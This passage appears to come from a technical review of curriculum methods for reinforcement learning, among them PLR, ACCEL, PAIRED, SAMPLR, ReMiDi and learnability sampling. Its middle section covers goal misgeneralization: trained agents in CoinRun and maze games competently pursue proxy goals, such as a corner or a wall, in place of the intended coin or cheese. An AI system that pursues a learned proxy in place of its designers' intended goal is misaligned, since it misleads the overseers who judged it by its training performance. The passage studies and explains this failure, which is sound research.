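| The mouse finds the cheese half the time and succeeds in this episode | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| The mouse finds the cheese half the time and fails in this episode | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The mouse goes to an empty corner, where the critic expects cheese, and has never found the cheese | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.99 |
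| The mouse still goes to the corner, but the critic now expects nothing | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The critic expects nothing, but the mouse once found the cheese by accident | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

When the mouse succeeds half the time, MaxMC is close to the true regret in every episode, while positive value loss switches between 0.40 and 0. When a mouse that always goes to the corner first arrives at an empty one, the L1 value loss rises above zero, but positive value loss stays at zero and MaxMC turns negative, so neither new score detects this failure.

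MaxMC has one important advantage. After a single accidental success, its score stays high for as long as the mouse keeps missing the cheese, so the curator keeps replaying the maze. If the mouse has never found the cheese, none of the three scores can stay high once the critic predicts zero return, because the agent's own play contains no evidence that a better return is possible.

### Robust PLR against PAIRED

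Jiang and colleagues compared the methods in mazes of the same size as before, with at most 25 blocks. Each method had ten training runs of 250 million steps, and each trained agent made 100 attempts at each of eight test mazes. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 minus the fraction of the time limit the agent had used. The table gives average returns.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average of eight mazes |
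|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile adversary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Domain randomization | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Random search with selection did clearly better than the learned adversary. It also took less computing time, about 100 hours per run compared with 160 for PAIRED. Both versions of PLR also did better than the PAIRED agents from 2020, which had trained for 3 billion steps. The robust PLR agents had learned something close to the right-hand rule, a method of getting through a maze by following one wall.

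The evidence that robust PLR improves on ordinary PLR is weaker. Both used MaxMC here, so they differed only in whether the agent learned from new levels. The improvement was statistically significant when both had made the same number of policy updates, but by then robust PLR had taken 500 million steps, twice as many as ordinary PLR. Its average return at that point was 0.7. The advantage was clearer in the car-racing game. On 20 copies of Formula One tracks, robust PLR averaged 534 and ordinary PLR 408, although robust PLR had made only half as many updates. Domain randomization scored 341 and PAIRED 19.

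Jiang and colleagues also added replay to PAIRED, which raised its maze average from 0.2 to 0.4 and its racing score from 19 to 293. The combination still did no better than domain randomization in the mazes, and it did worse on the racetracks.

All these differences depend on how good the random mazes are. With 50 blocks and 500 million steps, domain randomization and all the replay methods solved almost every test maze. The main comparison used 25 blocks because that separated the methods better.

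### ACCEL: editing the levels that worked

Random search becomes less efficient as levels get more complicated. If an agent can already solve most random mazes, the generator may have to produce many before one is hard in an interesting way. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), a method that makes small random changes to levels the curator has already selected.

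ACCEL adds an editing step to robust PLR. In the maze experiments, about 20% of the levels were new ones from the generator, which the agent played only for scoring. The other 80% were replays. After the agent trained on a replayed level, ACCEL made five random edits to it, each of which added a block, removed one or moved the goal. The agent then played the edited maze without learning from it, and ACCEL stored the maze in a buffer of 4,000 if its positive value loss was high enough.

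The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. This isn't always true, because adding a single block can seal off the goal and reduce regret to zero. But a failed edit wastes only one episode, since an unsolvable maze gets a low score and doesn't enter the buffer.

In the main version of ACCEL, the generator supplies only empty rooms. A few added blocks are enough to challenge an untrained agent, so ACCEL keeps some of the first edited rooms. Once the agent has mastered these rooms, their scores fall, and mazes with more blocks and longer paths replace them. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 rounds of editing and tested four agents on it, each saved at a different point in training. All four could solve the version from round 27, but only the two most experienced did well on the version from round 63.

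Each method had five training runs, and each agent made 100 attempts at each of 12 test mazes. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. PLR here means robust PLR. The random generator placed up to 60 blocks.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average of 12 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile adversary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| PAIRED | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Domain randomization | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
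| Robust PLR | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The figures for PAIRED and the hostile adversary come from the 2021 experiments, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Agents trained with the other methods all made the same number of policy updates, and ACCEL's advantage over robust PLR was statistically significant. The researchers had used three of the 12 test mazes to choose their settings, which could have inflated the results. On the other nine, ACCEL starting from empty rooms still averaged 0.91, compared with 0.72 for robust PLR.

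The agents also tried mazes of 51 by 51 squares, more than ten times the area of the training mazes. ACCEL agents solved 53% of these and robust PLR agents 25%, while the other methods failed. At 101 by 101 squares, ACCEL's success rate dropped to 8% and robust PLR's to 4%.

To find out how much of this was due to the edits, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced each edited maze with another random one. After half the usual training, the average success rate was 0.58, against 0.79 with random edits. A learned editor, trained to produce mazes with a high positive value loss, reached 0.74, so random edits were at least as good as learned ones.

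Starting ACCEL from empty rooms made little difference in the mazes (0.90 against 0.88), but starting it from easy terrain made a large difference for a simulated two-legged robot walking over rough ground. The robot's average test return was 103 with robust PLR, 141 with ACCEL starting from random terrain, and 203 with ACCEL starting from easy terrain. About 60% of ACCEL's gain over robust PLR thus came from the easy start. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) examines the role of the easy start in experiments with four-legged robots.

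Editing can also make the buffer too uniform. In an experiment on a small grid with lava, an agent trained with a buffer of 4,000 levels and no new random levels did worse in tests than one trained with a buffer of 10,000 that did receive new random levels. In the smaller buffer, descendants of ten starting levels also made up a larger share of the highest-scoring levels. Such a curriculum might explore many variations on a few layouts and never reach others.

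Later work casts some doubt on the original maze comparisons. *JaxUED* (2024) reimplements PAIRED, both versions of PLR and ACCEL in a faster programming framework, and finds that domain randomization is competitive with the best of them on the standard maze task. This contradicts results from the earlier implementations but fits what Jiang and colleagues found with 50 blocks. The ranking of the methods seems to depend heavily on the random generator and on details of the code.

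The goal could be anywhere in the training mazes, so these experiments also can't show whether regret-based curricula prevent an agent from learning a wrong goal. Researchers didn't test that directly until 2025.

### What each method needs, and what Procgen allows

The methods differ in how much control they require over the environment. PLR and robust PLR need the least, because they only replay levels from their seeds. ACCEL has to change part of a stored level and load the result. PAIRED's adversary sets every free parameter, so it replaces the generator entirely. PAIRED also has to train two more networks.

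| Method | Where new levels come from | Control it needs | Possible in stock Procgen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | Random draws | Replaying a level from its seed | Yes |
| ACCEL | Small edits of stored levels, plus some new ones | A level editor | No |
| PAIRED | A learned adversary | Full control of the generator | No |

The options listed in OpenAI's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, let users set the first seed and the number of levels, which together determine the set of possible levels. Users can also choose a difficulty setting and change the appearance of some games. No option lets them move a wall, a coin or a piece of cheese. A program can save a game's state and return to it later, but the state is saved as a string of bytes, not as a map that someone could easily edit.

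Changing the seed can't replace editing the level in ACCEL, because adjacent seeds such as 41 and 42 can produce completely different mazes, so ACCEL's assumption about similar levels fails. An adversary could learn to pick seeds, but what it learned about one seed wouldn't apply to others.

Even replaying seeds takes some extra work, though the rules of the games can stay the same. The setup instructions for Facebook Research's PLR code include installing a "level-replay-compatible" version of Procgen, presumably because the standard version doesn't let a program choose a new seed for every episode.

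To use ACCEL or PAIRED, a researcher has to change the games themselves. The source code is public, and each game's own code is often less than 300 lines, so adding an editor to Maze is feasible. The researcher would also have to decide what the editor may change. If it can move only walls, the cheese in every edited maze will stay where the original generator put it.

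## 2019–2022: Procgen agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

A mouse that always finds the cheese in the same corner can collect every reward by going to that corner, without learning anything about cheese. In 2019, safety researchers suspected that agents would learn such shortcuts and keep using them in new levels, but they had no experiment that showed it. Two of them proposed games that could demonstrate this in September 2019.

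### The 2019 proposals

The suspicion that a model could learn a different objective from the one it was trained on came from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. The paper concerns trained models that are themselves optimizers, meaning they search through possible actions for those that score well on some objective. Developers choose the training objective, but they don't write down the one the model ends up with, so the two may differ. Hubinger and his co-authors use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making them match.

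In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of possible projects, Hubinger suggested looking for models that competently pursue a proxy in new situations while doing badly on the true reward. A clear example would help show that the problem was real. Knowing which proxies models tend to learn would also help researchers steer them towards the right goal.

Hubinger then described one such experiment in detail on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. An agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, marked by a green arrow. It then enters a larger maze in which the arrow is away from the end. The agent might get lost, or it might go to the end as intended. Hubinger worried that it might instead navigate skilfully to the arrow.

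In this example, the end of the maze is the true goal and the arrow is the proxy. That distinction depends only on the designer's intention, because the small mazes would look exactly the same if the designer had wanted an agent that finds arrows.

Hubinger also warned against making the demonstration too trivial. If two goals always coincide in training, it is hardly surprising when the agent learns the unintended one. A few days later, Matthew Barnett proposed a game that partly avoids this problem. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys and opening chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. When chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, the agent can do well by focusing on keys, because it will run into chests along the way. The designer then reverses the ratio and checks whether the agent keeps collecting keys it doesn't need. Barnett compared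 this to the human craving for calories, which was useful when food was scarce.

### Four games with a correct reward

A team formed through the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, modified Procgen to build versions of both games and added two of its own. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported the first results in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and called the problem an objective robustness failure. Rohin Shah, who had advised the team, proposed the name goal misgeneralization, and the revised paper appeared under that name at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022.

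The agents were networks without memory. By default, each agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, far more levels than in the PLR experiments. The reward was correct throughout, and the agents did not see the test levels during training.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Usual behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the far right, by the end wall | The coin is at a random spot within reach | The agent runs to the far right and often misses the coin |
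| Maze I | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is at a random spot | The agent goes to the upper right corner |
| Maze II | A yellow diagonal line is at a random spot | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line are at random spots | The agent goes to the yellow gem |
| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | The agent collects all the keys before it opens the last chests |

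In the conference version, Langosco and colleagues state that this behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds.

In the test, the CoinRun agent still avoided enemies and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, and it sometimes picked up the coin by accident. Maze I swapped the roles in Hubinger's example, so that the object was the true goal and the place was the proxy, and the agent learned to go to the place.

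In Maze II, the training target was a yellow line that could be anywhere in the maze, so the agent couldn't use location as a proxy. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there). In the 2021 version, the training target was a yellow gem, and the agent preferred a yellow star to a red gem. The agent favoured colour over shape in both versions, although yellow and red were the only colours involved.

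Going to the gem in Maze II is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted an agent that collects diagonal lines, but it is correct if the designer wanted one that collects yellow things.

Keys and Chests, which the team adapted from Heist, comes closest to addressing Hubinger's warning. Collecting keys is an imperfect proxy even in training, because an agent that only collected keys would earn nothing. The trained agent does open chests, but it goes out of its way to collect every key first, even though only half of them are useful. Occasionally it spends the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

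The harm is milder than in CoinRun unless the agent runs out of time. With the team's discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 100 steps late reduces its value by only about 10%. The average reward was much lower on the test levels than in training, but this is hard to interpret because the number of chests the agent can open also depends on how many keys and chests a level contains. The detours for useless keys are better evidence, but the agent might make them either because it values keys for themselves or because it has learned to collect everything first and open chests afterwards.

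### When behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

To decide whether a goal or a mechanical rule better explains an agent's path, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a framework from Laurent Orseau and colleagues. Orseau's team uses "agent" for a policy that pursues some reward function R and "device" for one that follows an unoptimized rule d. In each case, the probability of a trajectory τ, the path through a level, is an average over many possibilities:

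p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over all rewards R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over all devices d.

Here η_agt(R) and η_dev(d) are the prior probabilities of each reward R and rule d, before anyone sees the trajectory. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories.

Suppose a mouse takes a winding path to an empty corner. It might be aiming for any of 100 squares, all equally likely beforehand, and a mouse aiming for the corner would take this path half the time. The corner then contributes 0.5/100, or 0.005, to p_agt. If the devices produce the path with an average probability of 0.0001, the path is at least 50 times more probable under the goal-directed explanation. Since the mouse also earned no reward, it has misgeneralized its goal.

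The result depends on which devices the researchers allow. In their test on a 20-by-20 grid, a device reacted only to the kind of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal). One such device goes right whenever the square ahead is empty, so a straight run to the right across an open grid could count as mechanical even if the policy was goal-directed. This would be a problem in CoinRun, where running right is the behaviour in question, but the team didn't calculate these probabilities for the Procgen games.

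The researchers also name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not in the test.

Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But meeting them doesn't guarantee goal misgeneralization. Which goal an agent learns depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favor one solution when several fit the data. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer proxies that are easier to learn than the true goal, either because they involve simpler features or because they give more frequent feedback.

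### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to test whether the CoinRun agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall. The results supported "move right" as the actor's proxy, while the critic had learned a proxy based on location.

Attribution maps show how strongly small changes to each pixel would affect the critic's estimate. The end wall strongly influenced the estimate in both training and test levels, but the coin did so only occasionally. The researchers caution that the coin might still matter somewhat. They described another test in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Koch's username). They tracked the critic's estimate through one test episode, and it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall than when it came near the coin.

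This matters for curricula because PLR and its successors use the critic to score levels. The scores therefore depend on the proxy the critic has learned, which may differ from the one that determines the agent's actions. Watching the agent play would not reveal the critic's value estimates.

### How many levels with a moved coin?

The agents had trained on 100,000 different layouts without learning to look for the coin. The varied layouts taught them to run and jump, but the coin was always by the wall. To break that link, Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. The conference version extends the range to 20%.

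An agent that died or got stuck counted as a capability failure, and one that missed the coin but reached the end of the level counted as goal misgeneralization. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the researchers also measured how often agents picked up an invisible coin. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones, so the coin seems to have influenced them a little.

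An agent that always runs to the end loses less than 2% of its training reward on these levels, because it hits some of the coins by accident. One guess is that this small penalty is enough because nothing in the other 98% of levels pushes against the correction. When the coin is at the end of the level, looking for it earns as much as running right, so even an occasional penalty for ignoring it always pushes the policy the same way. If looking for the coin had reduced the agent's reward on ordinary levels, 2% might have been too little.

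The result in Maze I was less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and trained agents with regions of different sizes, from 1 to 16. They then tested them in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Test reward improved as the region grew, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the proxy was no longer perfect. Once the region covers more than a few squares, a mouse that walks to the exact corner and stops will usually miss the cheese. The agents had presumably learned a mixed rule, such as heading for the upper right and then taking any cheese nearby.

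Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and about 100 million training levels. They varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Each result averages ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per trained agent.

Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, so nearly all their test reward came from accidental contact. But agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. Shah and colleagues conclude that even mild diversity in coin position is enough for the agent to learn the right goal.

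The "mild" variation probably affected most of the training levels. The researchers varied the coin's position in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the rightmost 20% presumably means three positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%. The coin would then be short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels. Koch and colleagues changed far fewer levels, but the coin could be anywhere in them. Either kind of variation worked in CoinRun.

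Small shifts were enough in CoinRun but not in Maze I, perhaps because the CoinRun agent starts at the far left and passes the coin on its way right. A rule such as "go right until there is a coin nearby, then take it" will therefore work almost wherever the coin is. The corresponding rule for the maze, "go to the upper right until there is cheese nearby", fails when the cheese is at the lower left. The CoinRun agents may thus have kept part of the old proxy without losing any reward. One could check this by starting the agent in the middle of a level with the coin to its left.

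### Are these just capability failures?

Some readers doubt that these experiments have anything to do with goals. In their view, the agent fails because the environment changes and it has no chance to learn about the change, and machine-learning systems often fail in unfamiliar conditions.

The researchers reply by comparing goal misgeneralization with ordinary failure. Langosco and colleagues' example of ordinary failure is a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. Shah and colleagues compare the two kinds of failure using an agent that another team had trained in a three-dimensional world. Its task is to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it can learn by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated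 past the obstacles as well as before but followed the bot to a large negative score. Acting at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

A narrower version of the objection, that the CoinRun agent may be unable to recognize a coin that isn't beside the wall, is harder to answer. Langosco and colleagues mention this possibility. In the 2021 forum post, they looked for features inside a trained network that respond to coins. One feature clearly did when the coin was in its usual place. When they moved the coins, several features responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground, and they called the results somewhat inconclusive. Under their definition, an agent that competently heads for the wrong place has misgeneralized its goal whether or not it can recognize the coin.

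Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment. They consider it capable if it could learn to do so with little extra training compared with learning the task from scratch. Otherwise, they count the case as a capability failure. One could test this in CoinRun by measuring how quickly a trained agent learns to collect moved coins, but their account of the game doesn't include such a test. The 2% result suggests that the agent would learn quickly, though it isn't conclusive because those agents had seen moved coins during their original training.

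Koch and colleagues also accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to identify the coin as its goal when the training levels didn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level. They see this ambiguity as central to the problem. A designer who overlooks it will see the agent perform perfectly in training but won't be able to tell from those results which goal it has learned.

### Diversity and the designer's knowledge

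Goal misgeneralization looks easy to cure in CoinRun because the researchers had created the problem themselves by fixing the coin's position. They knew what the proxy was, so they knew which levels to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later formally defined such levels and called them distinguishing levels. In the 2% experiment, the added levels were of the same kind as the test levels, so the agents had already practised what the test required. Shah and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect, since their agents also succeeded with coins in parts of the level where they had never seen one.

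Maze II shows how a designer can remove one proxy and leave another. The target's position varied freely in training, which fixes the problem in CoinRun and Maze I, but every target had the same colour and shape, so the agent could still follow either one. A designer thinking only about location would have considered this training set diverse.

Sometimes the variation that matters is in episode length rather than layout. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world where an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent but bring no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is sensible. In a test of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on but kept collecting shields instead of apples.

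The agent had earned points for apples and never for shields, so its training contained evidence of the true goal. But an agent that always preferred shields also did well in short episodes. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem because the agent then experienced a world without monsters. A curriculum that only rearranged the objects and kept episodes at 25 steps would probably not have solved it.

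The agent that followed the wrong bot is more worrying, because nobody had designed it to fail. Its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners. That is a plausible remedy, but they had already learned from the failure which kind of variety was missing.

Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with diverse training is that developers would have to anticipate every feature that stays constant in training but might change later. Their example is an assistant that learned to schedule restaurant dinners before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking tables after the pandemic starts. They also note that many of their examples were designed to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is in practice.

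In later work on CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) report an agent that extends its goal correctly to new situations without any reward information from them. *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly* describes the set-up, in which the agent gets rewards only on levels with the coin at the end but also has access to unlabelled levels with the coin elsewhere. The designer no longer has to score the agent's behaviour on the new levels, but someone still has to supply levels in which the coin has moved.

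A curriculum could help when the generator already produces levels that separate the goal from the proxy, but too rarely. The smallest nonzero share of levels with a moved coin that Koch and colleagues report is 2%. With the cheese outside the corner in only 1 of every 1,000 mazes, random sampling supplies one-twentieth as many exceptions. Replaying the exceptions could make up the difference even if nobody knew the proxy, provided the curriculum's score distinguished them while the agent was still going to the corner.

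## 2022–2025: Problems with minimax regret and with its estimates

Replay can correct a wrong goal only if the curriculum's scores track regret and training on high-regret levels produces the behaviour the designer wants. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers found situations in which one or the other condition fails.

### When a curriculum changes the odds

Some features of a level are invisible to the agent. A driver can't see black ice on the road ahead, so the right speed depends on how common ice is. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) point out that a curriculum changes how often such features occur. If it selects icy roads often because they are hard, the agent may learn to expect ice and drive slowly in fair weather. They call this change in frequency curriculum-induced covariate shift.

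In the smallest example, the agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then has to eat either an apple or a banana. Only one of them brings a reward, and the agent can't see which. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and worth 3, while the banana is correct in 30% and worth 10. Always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 on average, compared with 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the apple. The apple becomes the better choice only if it is correct in more than 10/13 (about 77%) of levels.

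A curriculum that maximizes regret can easily cross this line. As long as the agent eats bananas, it has a regret of 3 on apple levels and none on banana levels, so the curriculum selects apple levels until the agent switches. The agent then has a regret of 10 on banana levels, and the curriculum swings back. This happened in training with robust PLR, whose agents did worst of all. Domain randomization kept the right frequencies, but its agents levelled off at an average return of about 1.0 because they got no easy start with fewer rooms. (Even without the swings, minimax regret isn't quite what the designer wants here. The minimax-regret policy eats the apple 3 times in 13 and earns about 2.8.)

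The simplest correction, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, lets the curriculum choose the rooms but draws the correct fruit at the real 70:30 ratio. This worked well in the fruit game, but in the icy-road example the agent would rarely practise on ice.

Their main method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the curriculum select icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, the algorithm works out how likely ice is on each part of the track from the agent's observations so far and the real frequency of ice. It draws a hypothetical state from these probabilities, applies the agent's action there, and trains the agent on the resulting reward and next state. The agent therefore practices in the situations icy tracks lead to, but learns the real odds of meeting more ice.

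The researchers tested this in a racing game where ice removes all grip and covers about 6% of the track on average. The table gives average returns on copies of Formula One tracks, over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
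| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding at the real frequencies and better on icier tracks. Robust PLR did worst throughout because it showed agents less ice than random sampling did, not because it made them too cautious. It probably showed less ice because agents can earn more reward on dry tracks, so their regret can be higher there. SAMPLR depends on knowing the real frequencies and on a simulator that can be set to any state. In this experiment, a second simulator supplied the hypothetical states exactly.

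A mouse that can see the whole maze doesn't have this problem. Jiang and colleagues show that, as long as the curriculum still includes every level, changing how often levels appear affects the best behaviour only when the agent can't tell from its observations which level it is in. When the mouse can see the cheese, its best route is the same whether mazes with the cheese outside the corner make up 0.1% or 50% of training. A curriculum can therefore replay them very often without changing which policy is optimal.

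### When regret can't fall any further

Hidden information can also keep regret above zero. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1, and going to the wrong end earns −1. The best policy for each maze earns 1. An agent that picks a side at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 in both mazes. No policy can lower the regret in one maze without raising it in the other. The researchers call this irreducible regret.

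If there are also ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal, an agent that can't solve any of them has a regret of at most 0.9 there. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore keep selecting the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The agent already satisfies minimax regret, since no policy has a lower maximum regret, yet it may fail in every ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

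Their remedy, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, works in rounds. The first round finds a minimax-regret policy for all levels. The second sets aside the levels that the adversary selected and keeps the agent's behaviour unchanged in every situation that can arise in them. It then minimises the largest regret on the remaining levels. Later rounds repeat this until no levels remain. In the example, the first round produces a policy that chooses at random in the T-mazes, and the second trains the agent in ordinary mazes.

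Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy still satisfies minimax regret over all levels and that no round increases the largest regret on the remaining levels. But that regret may not be the lowest possible, because earlier rounds restrict what the agent can do.

Their algorithm, Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi), approximates these rounds with several level buffers. It runs robust PLR on the first buffer for a fixed number of steps, then starts a second buffer that excludes levels the agent can't distinguish from those in the first. The agent uses the same network throughout, but during the second round it learns only from the parts of an episode that could not have occurred on the earlier levels. In theory, the rounds continue until the adversary has selected every level, but in practice ReMiDi runs only a small number, such as four.

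The experiments used true regret, so bad estimates can't explain the results. When the adversary could choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly in ordinary ones. ReMiDi moved on to the ordinary mazes and did better. In another experiment, where the adversary could blindfold the agent, robust PLR again trained almost entirely on levels with irreducible regret, although its agents still learned to solve many test mazes.

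The clearest failure came in a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. The correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1, but both amounts are ten times larger on levels where the agent can't see which lever is correct and has to guess. Guessing leaves a regret of about 19.7, while regret on the other levels is at most 2. Robust PLR trained almost exclusively on the guessing levels, and its agents failed to pull the correct lever even when they could see which one it was. ReMiDi's agents always pulled the correct lever in that case. On the guessing levels, both methods' agents succeeded about once in 64 attempts, the rate expected by chance.

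The researchers also trained four simulated robots to walk. In some levels, the robot instead had to perform an action it had no way of knowing. ReMiDi achieved higher returns on ordinary walking for every robot, for example 344 against 126 for a two-legged walker and 257 against −50 for a four-legged "ant".

Beukman and colleagues built all these environments to contain irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many standard benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the scores used in practice estimate regret poorly, so better estimates could make stagnation more common.

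The cheese mazes have no irreducible regret if the mouse can see the cheese. But other levels in the same training set could draw a curriculum away from them. Suppose the set also includes a pair of T-mazes with rewards of 2 and −2. Regret there can't fall below about 2, twice what the mouse can lose by missing its cheese. A policy that guesses in the T-mazes and goes to the corner everywhere else would satisfy minimax regret, despite having the wrong goal.

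### Scores that rise with success

Most curricula use estimates instead of true regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined these estimates in *No Regrets* after finding that the leading methods did no better than domain randomization in JaxNav, their simulator for teams of robots. A JaxNav robot senses nearby walls with lasers and has to steer to a goal without hitting anything.

The researchers used a single robot and the best agent they had trained with PLR and MaxMC. They ran the agent on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 100%. The agent then played these levels again, and the researchers compared each level's scores with its success rate.

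On solvable levels, regret falls as the success rate rises, so a good estimate should have a strong negative correlation with success. But the correlation was +0.61 for MaxMC, +0.51 for positive value loss and only 0.07 for the older L1 value loss. MaxMC and positive value loss thus tended to favour levels that the agent could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the estimates are poor because the critic can't predict returns accurately when the robot sees only its surroundings, which makes the scores noisy.

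These correlations come from one agent in one environment. The researchers also don't mention removing unsolvable levels, which would fall into the lowest band and should get a low score. But the level buffers also contained mostly easy levels, and that finding covers four combinations of method and score.

The researchers wanted levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. They measured this with learnability, a score they took from Tzannetos and colleagues. If p is the agent's success rate on a level,

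learnability = p(1 − p).

The first factor is the agent's chance of a success it can learn from, and the second is how much it could still improve. The product is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The table shows the buffers' contents, averaged over training and three runs.

| Method and score | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
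|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

Sampling for Learnability (SFL), the researchers' replacement for these methods, chooses levels without a critic. In single-robot JaxNav, the agent plays 5,000 random levels after every 50 rounds of training, and SFL keeps the 100 with the highest learnability. The agent trains on these until the next search. The extra play takes little time because many levels run in parallel and the network doesn't learn from them. A training run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 84 for robust PLR.

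To compare the trained agents, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels and gave each agent ten attempts at every one. They then selected the levels where each agent had done worst, such as the bottom 1%, and tested it on them again so that bad luck in the first test wouldn't lower its score. SFL was more robust than PLR and ACCEL by this measure, both in JaxNav and in the usual MiniGrid mazes. On the hand-designed mazes that earlier studies had used, most methods performed about equally well.

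One comparison suggests that the older methods did poorly because they estimated regret badly, not because they pursued it. When the researchers scored levels by 1 − p and allowed only solvable ones, the score was close to true regret, and the agents did as well as SFL's in JaxNav. Without the solvability check, the same score did badly because it favoured impossible levels. Replacing MaxMC with learnability as the score also improved PLR and ACCEL.

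Much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out the levels that the agent always or never solves. A version of SFL that treated all other levels equally did worse than SFL itself but still beat the older methods, both in JaxNav and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with varying rules and goals. This filter is sensible for teaching skills, but a level that the agent never solves isn't necessarily impossible, as *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes in criticizing SFL. For example, the corner-seeking mouse never solves the mazes that would correct its goal, so the filter would leave them out.

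### A curriculum that provably converges

The guarantees for PAIRED and robust PLR apply only if training reaches an equilibrium, and nothing ensures that it does. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the first proof of convergence for this kind of training. They replaced the level-building network with a list of probabilities y, one for each level in a fixed set. The adversary adjusts the list to maximize

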